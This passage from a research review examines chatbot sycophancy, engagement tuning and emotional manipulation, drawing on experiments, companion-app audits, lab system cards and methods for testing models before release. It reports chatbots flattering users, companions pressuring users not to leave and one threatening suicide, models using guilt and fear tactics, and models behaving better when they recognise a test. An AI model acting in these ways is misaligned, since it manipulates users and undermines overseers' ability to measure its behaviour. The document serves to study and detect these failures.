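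These cases are poor evidence about HH, which was the default for only a few days. They concern GPT-4o more broadly, and they can't show how often such crises occur or how many would have happened without a chatbot.

More cases followed in June 2026. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that a Canadian woman sued over her daughter's suicide, and that Florida's attorney general sued after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. The shootings raise the question of when a chatbot should refuse to answer, as well as how it should care for the user. OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged the individuals to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with police in both shooting cases. Florida also alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to children while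 hiding serious risks, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*.

Later that month a group of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents. New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) counts 42 states, while Condon says only "several". The subpoena covers user engagement and retention, sycophancy, advertising, health data and the treatment of minors and older people, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*.

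Tech Times suggests that the states want to know whether training a chatbot to flatter people amounts to deceiving consumers. That reading of the request is plausible, but the attorneys general haven't publicly explained their legal theory. OpenAI said it would engage constructively with them. By early December 2026 there were no public reports of findings, charges or a settlement. The investigation could still reveal how much each change contributed to the flattery, if OpenAI tested this internally and the states publish the results.

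## How people respond to flattering and clinging chatbots

People who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update before its full release seemed to like it, but they may have liked its other improvements more than its flattery. Experiments can separate the two effects by changing only how a chatbot treats the user. Much of the worry about engagement tuning assumes that people reward replies that are bad for them, and these experiments test that assumption.

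### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit. Reddit readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants, who knew neither verdict, read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or explained why it was wrong.

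In the live experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot, GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how approving replies changed participants' answers relative to critical replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, tone also varied | Imagined dispute, stated source also varied | Real conflict, live chat |
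|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the conflict meant apologizing, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. People also had more trust in the approving chatbot's competence and honesty. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study, they described it as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

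The main weakness is the comparison with a critical chatbot. The preprint shows that this chatbot was instructed in the live experiment to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so it may have condemned some people who had behaved well. People may have preferred the approving chatbot partly because they disliked unfair criticism. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as approval. A better comparison would be a chatbot that judged each case on its merits.

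The approving chatbot was more realistic, since it endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. The researchers gave eleven such models 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

The preference for approval was fairly mild. In the live experiment, willingness to return was 13% higher for the approving chatbot, which implies that the critical one averaged about 4.7 out of 7. Even people whose behaviour the chatbot had called unacceptable were, on average, somewhat inclined to use it again. Participants stated these intentions after a single conversation, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone came back.

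A friendly tone did not add to the effect. In one experiment, participants read either a warm or a machine-like version of the reply, and the tone didn't detectably affect how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A company could therefore make a chatbot's tone warmer without making its bad advice more persuasive. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth tends to change the content of a model's replies as well as their tone.

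The same replies influenced people just as much when labelled as coming from an AI as when labelled as human, even though people gave the AI-labelled ones lower ratings. The effects held across age, personality and familiarity with AI, so flattery doesn't only influence vulnerable users. The experiments provide little evidence about severe harm, because the researchers deliberately asked for fairly minor conflicts.

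### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

A chatbot can also keep people talking by making it awkward to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then sent a message saying goodbye.

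Replies applied emotional pressure 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. No replies on Flourish, a wellness app, did so, and including it lowers the average to about 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

These figures don't show that engagement tuning caused the behaviour. It could also come from developers' instructions or from characters imitating clingy people in fiction, and De Freitas and colleagues don't determine the cause. Goodbyes are also missing from many conversations. Only 12% to 23% of conversations in three other sets of chat records contained one, though longer conversations were more likely to include one.

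To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five replies based on those from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the same five replies or a plain "Okay. That's all for now". They imagined the exchange came from an app they used and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

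| Reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
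| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

All five replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. Only the last three significantly increased people's intention to leave the app. The promise of one more thing led to about sixteen times as many messages as a neutral goodbye, without making people more likely to say they would quit. Pleading led to less than one extra message per person and put many people off. After the Jessie experiment, some participants compared their experiences on Reddit, and one complained that the chatbot had become "suddenly possessive and clingy".

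Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain the additional messages in general, but enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, and one wrote "You can't stop me". A reward model that predicts whether people will keep chatting, as one of Meta's did, would score an angry or polite second goodbye as a success.

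The hook worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. It may depend on people not recognizing the manipulation. In a later summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

Neither experiment involved people who were really attached to the chatbot. Participants said goodbye to Jessie because the researchers told them to, and those who rated the imaginary app had never used it. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might forgive its pleading or find it much harder to resist.

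### What users say about it

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need looking after and pressed for a more intense relationship. Some made unwanted sexual advances or drew users into arguments. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

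The researchers recruited through Reddit, Discord and RedNote, and approached people who had posted publicly about their experiences. This made people with dramatic stories more likely to take part, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is. It does show that the pressure can extend well beyond a single goodbye, and that some people stay in these relationships, at least for a time, even though they dislike how they are treated.

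Whether people object to manipulation also depends on whether they notice it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 34 participants compared manipulative and neutral replies in eleven situations. They readily spotted sexualized role-play, invasions of privacy and commercial bias. They often missed flattery or considered it normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgment. Most resisted manipulation that they recognised as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it when it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. This group's ratings would train a chatbot to give such replies, though the group's size is uncertain with so few participants.

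### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The best experimental evidence on longer use comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In this trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. A system prompt made the engaging voice more expressive and responsive.

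People used the engaging voice, an example of persona tuning, for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. But people with the engaging voice scored slightly lower than those using text for emotional dependence on the chatbot (by 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5) and for loneliness (by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4). The neutral voice had similar advantages over text.

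These estimates are harder to interpret because they adjust for how long people chatted, which depended partly on the version they received. If the engaging voice made people more dependent by keeping them talking, the adjustment would hide some of that harm. Comparing the groups as originally assigned, without adjusting for use, would avoid this problem.

People assigned to discuss personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything (by 0.03), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06). People in the trial were also asked whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that in the group assigned to personal subjects, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. The changes were 5.4% and 9.5% among people who could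 discuss anything, and negligible among those assigned to impersonal subjects.

The researchers assigned the subjects at random, so the difference between these groups is good evidence that personal conversations shift people's stated preferences. It is less clear whether that shift is harmful, because the same people scored lower for dependence, and someone can come to like confiding in a chatbot without feeling distressed when it is unavailable.

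The trial's more alarming results are correlations. People who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But people largely chose how long to chat, and someone whose social life is getting worse may well turn to a chatbot more. People who trusted the chatbot more or had used companion apps before also ended up more dependent on it, but those findings are correlations too.

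Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely during the four weeks and socialized slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it and the time of year could have affected both. Participants also spent little time with ChatGPT, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour.

People who use chatbots much more intensely are hard to study in a trial of this kind. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes a companion analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. Emotional conversations were rare overall, and even among heavy users of voice mode, only a small group had them often. This group was more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

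### Too much personality

*Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) found some evidence that people don't always prefer a more enthusiastic chatbot. If they did, competition would push every company towards the extreme. In the study, 150 people each planned a day in New York with one of three versions of a GPT-4o travel assistant. The versions expressed low, medium or high levels of all five broad personality traits, including agreeableness, extraversion and emotional stability.

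The medium version scored significantly higher than the low one on intelligence, enjoyment, human-likeness, trust, likeability and people's intention to adopt it. It beat the high version significantly only on intelligence and likeability, so the abstract's claim that it outperformed both extremes on all six measures is too strong. The experiment doesn't show that people would be less willing to use an assistant with too much personality.

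People also rated an assistant higher when its personality was closer to their own. This may partly explain why the medium version did well, since it sat at the midpoint of every trait and so couldn't be very far from anyone. A company that matched the assistant's personality to each user's might get higher ratings than one that gave everyone the medium version.

The experiment provides little evidence about flattery, since all five traits changed together and planning a trip gives a chatbot few chances to endorse a bad decision. An excessive personality may also irritate people more during a ten-minute planning task than in a companion chatbot, whose users often want an intense personality. The findings fit the complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025, when its flattery was obvious. Users' dislike of excess therefore gives a company a reason to tone down obvious flattery, but not to remove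 flattery that users mistake for good advice.

### When approval and retention diverge

Judging a chatbot by whether people keep coming back, rather than by their reactions to each reply, works when users can tell something is wrong. People rate a cold travel assistant poorly and don't plan to adopt it, so both measures give a reason to improve it. Pleading with users as they leave lengthens the session but makes them want to quit the app, so a company that looked at retention would have a commercial reason to stop the pleading.

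Retention offers much less protection against flattering advice. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated such advice more highly and said they were more likely to return. At Meta, early heart reactions were also associated with later use. The person harmed by bad advice about a quarrel may be the friend who never gets an apology, and neither ratings nor retention would capture that friend's experience. Retention might also miss the problem with promising "one more thing", which kept people chatting after they had said they wanted to leave but did not increase their intention to quit.

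Retention can even rise because leaving has become harder. A user who stays because a companion chatbot has threatened suicide counts the same in retention figures as one who stays because the conversations help. To tell them apart, a company would have to ask users whether they want to use the product as much as they do, and pay particular attention to those who say no but keep using it.

It is unclear how long flattery's advantage lasts. People may tire of it, or lose trust after acting on bad advice, as some Claude users who expressed regret in Sharma and colleagues' data apparently did. To find out, a company could randomly assign users to a flattering or a candid version of the same model and follow them for several months. It would need to record how their decisions and relationships turned out, as well as whether they came back. None of these studies did that, so the evidence that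 people reward flattery is good for first conversations but weak for long-term use.

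## Tests of model outputs before release

If people rate flattering advice highly and say they would come back for more, a company can't count on its users to report a chatbot that flatters them, so it has to examine the replies itself. The usual method is to give the old and new versions the same prompts, score both sets of replies and compare the scores. This reveals a change only if the prompts provoke flattery and the scoring detects it.

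### Refusing harmful requests

A refusal benchmark needs both harmful requests that the model should decline and harmless requests on sensitive subjects that it should answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results for both types across 16 policy areas in seven languages. The company tested the model on its own and with the system prompt from Claude.ai, its consumer product.

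| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | 96.94% | 94.67% |
| Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai prompt | 99.54% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | 0.01% | 0% |
| Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai prompt | 0.59% | 0.34% |

Without a system prompt, unsafe replies rose from about 3.1% to 5.3%. Testing only the consumer product would have missed the increase, because that product's system prompt offset it. Businesses that build on the model with their own prompts don't get that protection automatically, though Anthropic also applies other safeguards in production.

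The results depend as much on the scoring as on the prompts. In one scenario, the model declined to give a dose for injecting a drug but described how to inject more safely. A search for refusal phrases, like the one Cheung and Yang used, would count this reply as a refusal. Anthropic counts a reply as unsafe if it gives useful detail, even if it also discourages drug use, so some of the increase may reflect strict grading of well-meant advice. Anthropic doesn't link the increase to persona tuning, and a benchmark score can't show what caused a change.

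OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on harder prompts because recent models had nearly reached the top score on the older ones. OpenAI built these tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which gives a new model an advantage. Suppose two models each fail 10% of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests, where it expected earlier models to score poorly on prompts designed to defeat them. To look for drift, a company also needs prompts chosen without regard to either version's mistakes.

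### Facts and personal advice

Before release, a company can test the old and new versions of a chatbot on Ibrahim and colleagues' questions, with and without the added sadness or false beliefs, and compare how much the additions increase each version's errors. Suppose the old version gets 10% of plain questions wrong and 12% wrong when the user is sad, while the new version gets 12% and 20% wrong. The new version's error rate is only two percentage points higher on plain questions, but eight points higher when the user is sad.

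These tests are easy to score, but they cover only subjects with a right answer. They can also miss a model that is able to give the correct answer but gives a false one. Anthropic checks for this with MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict its own stated beliefs. Fable 5.1 did worse than recent Claude models, and more often followed system prompts that called for a falsehood it treated as fairly harmless. A chatbot might easily treat a flattering falsehood the same way.

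Tests of personal advice need a different standard, because a quarrel between friends has no established correct answer. Cheng and colleagues used disputes where Reddit readers had judged the poster to be at fault. A release test should also include people who behaved well, or a model could improve its score by criticising everyone. Readers' verdicts are only majority opinions, and a model's training data may include old posts and their verdicts. Recent disputes, judged by people the company recruits, would be a better test.

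### Long conversations with people in distress

Testing whether a chatbot gives way after prolonged pleading requires more than a single question. For its longer tests, Anthropic has experts write a description of a user's personality, aims and tactics. Another Claude model plays that user, and the score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

In tests on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.3% of risky single messages but behaved appropriately in only 60% of longer conversations. With Claude.ai's system prompt, it behaved appropriately in 94% of the longer conversations. The single-message and longer tests use different prompts and grading, so length may not explain the whole gap. Reviewers found that the model sometimes agreed that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions, or validated a user's fears about seeking help.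 These replies otherwise discouraged self-harm and pointed the user towards other people, so they would probably have passed a refusal test.

The 60% figure has a margin of error of 14 points, roughly what 50 independent conversations would give. Fable 5 scored 58%, so the test can't show which of the two is better. Reliably detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 conversations with each version. In June 2026 Anthropic did report that Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5 had got worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and said changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with the problem.

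OpenAI also tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. GPT-6 Astra improved on all of these tests, with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

To cover a wider range of behaviour, Anthropic has one model investigate another in about 4,100 simulated sessions. A judge model scores the sessions on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy, encouragement of delusions and warmth. The latest model was less sycophantic overall than its predecessors, and less warm than Mythos 5. One comparison is weak evidence, but scores from many releases could show whether warmth and sycophancy tend to rise together.

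The audit's breadth makes it less sensitive to any one problem. The judge scores nearly every session on nearly every quality, even when the two are unrelated. Suppose 40 of 2,000 scenarios involved a deluded user, and the score for encouraging delusions rose from 1 to 6 out of 10 in those alone. The average would rise by only a tenth of a point. A company looking for this harm should therefore report the relevant scenarios separately. Anthropic also says its audit has limited coverage of very long interactions, in which a user may gradually talk a model into bad behaviour.

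### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Some benchmarks test directly for manipulation. DarkBench uses single prompts to test for manipulative design, including sycophancy and tactics for keeping users. But a benchmark can't show whether a manipulative reply would change anyone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine experiments, run at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

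Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal of persuading participants. In one condition they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. They then measured whether people's views had changed and whether people would act on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

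A judge model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The two versions were about equally persuasive on policy, and both changed people's views more than the cards did. Manipulation sometimes helped in the other subjects, strengthening more people's existing views about investments and reversing more people's preferences about supplements.

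The tactics also seemed to differ in how well they worked. People were less likely to come round to the model's view in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in those where it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. Akbulut and colleagues treat these correlations as exploratory. They argue that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it bypasses their ability to decide for themselves. On that view, a rise in manipulative replies is a concern even if a trial finds no effect on people's beliefs.

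A chatbot tuned for engagement could still become more harmful without any change in these measures. The eight tactics don't include flattery or asking a user to stay, and the experiments left out companionship, romance and mental health. The 8.8% rate is a poor estimate of how often the model manipulates people in ordinary use, because the model had a hidden goal in every test conversation. The model used more manipulative tactics with simulated participants than with real people, so tests that rely on simulated users may overstate the problem.

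### Benign and pressuring instructions

A company can also make a chatbot more manipulative through its system prompt. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of system prompts in 1,000 scenarios, such as a person near retirement choosing between a safe deposit and a riskier investment. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative tactics.

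Only four of the 13 models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6) averaged more than 30 points out of 150. These four are among the more capable models in the study. GPT-5.4 is too, but it scored significantly lower, so more capable models don't always score high.

The researchers then gave DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 two other kinds of instruction. The benign instructions were to provide objective, complete information and respect the user's autonomy. The pressuring instructions were to steer the user towards an option, keep the conversation going or make the user more dependent. A company that cared only about engagement might write something close to these pressuring instructions.

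| Tactic | Change in DeepSeek's score, benign instructions | Change in DeepSeek's score, pressuring instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dependence | −1.41 | +0.70 |
| Emotional blackmail | −1.03 | +0.36 |
| Fabrication | −0.60 | −0.47 |

With GPT-5.4, neither kind of instruction much affected how well the simulated user resisted. The same prompt can therefore be risky with one model and fairly harmless with another, so a company needs to test each new model with the prompt it intends to use.

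These changes are hard to interpret because the starting point wasn't neutral. Even the main test's prompt gave the model a "hidden KPI" (a performance target), listed the user's weaknesses and asked the model to plan how to reach the target. The main scores therefore partly measure how readily the model follows manipulative instructions. The pressuring instructions might have shown a larger effect if the comparison had been with a model that had no such target.

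### Evidence from companion apps

Audits of real conversations can show what simulated ones leave out. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. The study looked for 14 signs that a user relied on the companion too much, such as deferring to it on important decisions. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of conversations but in 9.8% of users' messages. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations, or about 12.

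Nguyen and colleagues found that these signs didn't always accompany harm, and that their meaning depended on how they combined. One request for comfort is ordinary, but repeated requests from someone who has stopped seeing friends are more worrying. A test that scores each reply separately can pass every reply in such a conversation. The signs also appear in what the user writes, so a simulated user will show them only if its instructions include them. People chose which chats to donate, so the percentages are unreliable estimates for all users.

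In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), Chu, Wu and colleagues examined how chatbots respond to vulnerable users. They sorted about 47,000 turns into types, such as a user expressing distress or a chatbot giving advice, and estimated how likely each type of response was after each type of message. When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer practical advice. Replika was 22 points more likely than Character.AI to ask a question. Some of these gaps may be due to differences between the users and to how the researchers collected the chats.

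In the GPT-4.1 conversations, 110 people talked to the model weekly for four weeks, and it gradually asked distressed users fewer questions. The researchers see this as a loss of useful friction, but the model also had a memory of earlier sessions, so it may have needed to ask less. In either case, a test that starts every conversation without any history couldn't detect the change. A company could test for it by giving the old and new versions the same stored history and comparing their replies to the next message.

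### Which laboratories report these tests

OpenAI has published the most specific tests of emotional reliance. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that the company worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. The update came with new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, in which models check whether replies break OpenAI's rules, for example by encouraging an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

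The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in automated tests, the share of replies that followed the rules rose from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence, from 27% to 92% on psychosis, and from 77% to 91% on suicide. Experts who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones than with GPT-4o. That is a much smaller improvement than the 94% drop in failures on emotional dependence in the automated tests. The experts compared the update with a different older model, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the automated scores alone would make the improvement look larger.

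By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had made both kinds of test part of its pre-release safety review. In August 2026 OpenAI added tests for users under 18 and said it ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use. Emotional reliance is one of six areas in the under-18 tests for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. The company warns that the test cases are deliberately difficult, so the scores don't show how often such failures happen in normal use.

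Anthropic's latest card has sections on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, along with the audit's scores for sycophancy and delusions. It has no separate section on emotional reliance, but reviewers noted that in conversations about disordered eating, the model had become less likely to promise to always be available or to present itself as a confidant.

Google and xAI also report on manipulation, but mainly as a capability that someone could misuse. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for models that people could use to substantially change others' beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its model testing on the experiments with 10,101 people. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups manipulation with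 chemical weapons and cybersecurity. A model that isn't persuasive enough to be dangerous in an influence campaign could pass such an assessment and still regularly flatter lonely users.

### Finding harm that affects few users

How many conversations a test needs depends heavily on who the test users are. Suppose the old version of a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 0.5% of conversations. The new version does so in 50% of conversations with 2% of users, and is unchanged for everyone else. Its overall rate is then 0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 50%, or 1.49%. If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates, the number of conversations needed with each version is about

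n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With users drawn at random, n is about 1,600. If every test conversation is with someone from the affected group, p₂ is 50% and about 15 conversations are enough, after correcting the formula for very small samples.

A large company can easily run 1,600 simulated conversations, but random sampling becomes impractical when the affected group is smaller. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If the change affected only them, a random test would need about 150,000 conversations with each version, while a test aimed at that group would still need only about 15.

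A company rarely knows which users a new version will harm, but a rough guess helps a lot. If only one in five of its test users belonged to the affected group, it would need about 100 conversations. If the guess misses the group entirely, the company will find nothing, however many conversations it runs. This could easily happen with a model like the one in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, which learned to pick out users by their favourite colour. A broad random test is therefore worth running alongside several targeted ones. The conversations must also differ substantially, because a company learns little about 15 different people from 15 slight variations on one script.

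### Mistakes by judge models

Few companies can have people read thousands of conversations for every release, so most of these tests use a model as the judge. Even a judge that seems good can make rare harm much harder to find. If it catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the share of flagged conversations in the example with 2% of users would rise from 2.4% to 3.2%. Most flags would be false alarms. A random test would need about 7,100 conversations with each version instead of 1,600. The targeted test would need only about 22, because the change it has to detect is much larger.

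In the audit by Chu and colleagues, the judge found only about a third of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere. It was usually right when it applied these labels, so the chatbots did these things two and a half to three times as often as it recorded. The judge found 80% of the questions chatbots asked, so the result that GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions is more trustworthy.

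CogManip's judge was likely to err in the other direction, because Yue and colleagues told it that one extra empathetic sentence could be manipulation and that it shouldn't give zeros lightly. After adjusting for how harshly each person scored, they found a correlation of 0.46 between the judge's scores and people's, which they call strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The correlation is strong evidence that the two are related, but the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores. The human scores also varied a great deal, so some of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of defining manipulation.

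When a company compares two versions, a judge's mistakes partly cancel out if they are the same for both. Persona tuning can make the mistakes differ because it changes the style of the replies. If the new version contradicts people more gently, the judge may miss more of the contradictions and report a rise in sycophancy that hasn't happened. A judge that mistakes a warm tone for good care would instead rate a warmer version too favorably. To check for these errors, people should score a sample of replies from both versions without knowing which is which. As a related precaution, Akbulut and colleagues compared their judge with thousands of human labels from conversations about policy and used its ratings only for that subject.

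The judge can also be too similar to the model it assesses. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5 judged its successor, and it may share some of the successor's blind spots. A second judge from another company would help. Chu and colleagues used a Gemini model as their original judge, then had a Claude model relabel a fifth of the data. The two judges agreed on about 76% of the chatbots' replies, and the main findings held.

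### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned the possibility of being tested much more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour were modest, but Anthropic considers the trend worth watching. OpenAI says the same problem limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra can show.

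A new model can look safer than the one before it only because it recognises more tests. Suppose two versions both flatter users in 10% of conversations, but never when they recognise a test. If the old version recognised 20% of tests and the new one 60%, tests would show flattery rates of 8% and 4%, and the company would wrongly conclude that it had halved the problem.

More realistic tests should make a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested. Developers can take real conversations, with users' permission, and have the new version write the next reply. But the earlier replies in those conversations came from another model, and the new model's replies might never have led to that point. Partly for this reason, Anthropic uses real internal sessions sparingly in its audit.

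## Warning signs during training and rules for release

Tests of a finished model can show that it flatters people more than the previous version did, but by then the company has paid for the training and may not know which part of it to change. The company can learn more by checking before training which responses the reward model scores highly, and by monitoring the chatbot's behaviour and internal activity during training.

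### Auditing the reward

Matched pairs can reveal whether a reward model is biased against refusals. For each of several hundred harmful requests, someone writes a valid refusal and a compliant reply of similar length and tone. The reward model scores both, and the evaluator calculates the share of pairs in which the compliant reply scores higher. Han and colleagues noticed that their heart-predicting model sometimes penalized valid refusals, but they don't report how often. That share would have helped them judge how much safety reward they needed to offset the bias.

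The audit also needs harmless requests, each paired with a helpful answer and a needless refusal. A good reward model favours refusals for harmful requests and helpful answers for harmless ones. Testing refusals in several tones is also useful, because if the model penalizes curt refusals but not kind ones, training may only make the chatbot's refusals kinder.

Pairs of frank and flattering replies test care for the user in the same way. The company should score them with the same rewards it will use for that kind of prompt in training. Those may not include the safety reward, as in Meta's heart experiment.

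A company can also audit the human comparisons that a reward model learns from. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of such comparisons. A judge model rated how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply.

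| Collection | All claims (percentage points) | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Of the collections compared, Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of replies, most strongly favours agreeing with people who are wrong about a moral or personal matter. An audit that checked only the averages would instead rank Anthropic's collection as the riskiest.

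Written grading instructions deserve the same scrutiny when a judge model supplies the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using grading instructions that either stressed values like supportiveness and empathy or played them down. After 1,000 steps, the instructions that stressed these values had led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the results in both directions.

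Even a reward that ignores users' approval can make a model more sycophantic. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology:

change in the average level of a trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how much of the trait a reply shows, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that reply's probability. Cov is their covariance, which is positive if replies with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose half of a model's replies are flattering and half are frank, and one step multiplies the probability of the flattering replies by 1.1 and the frank ones by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of flattering replies rises from 50% to 55%.

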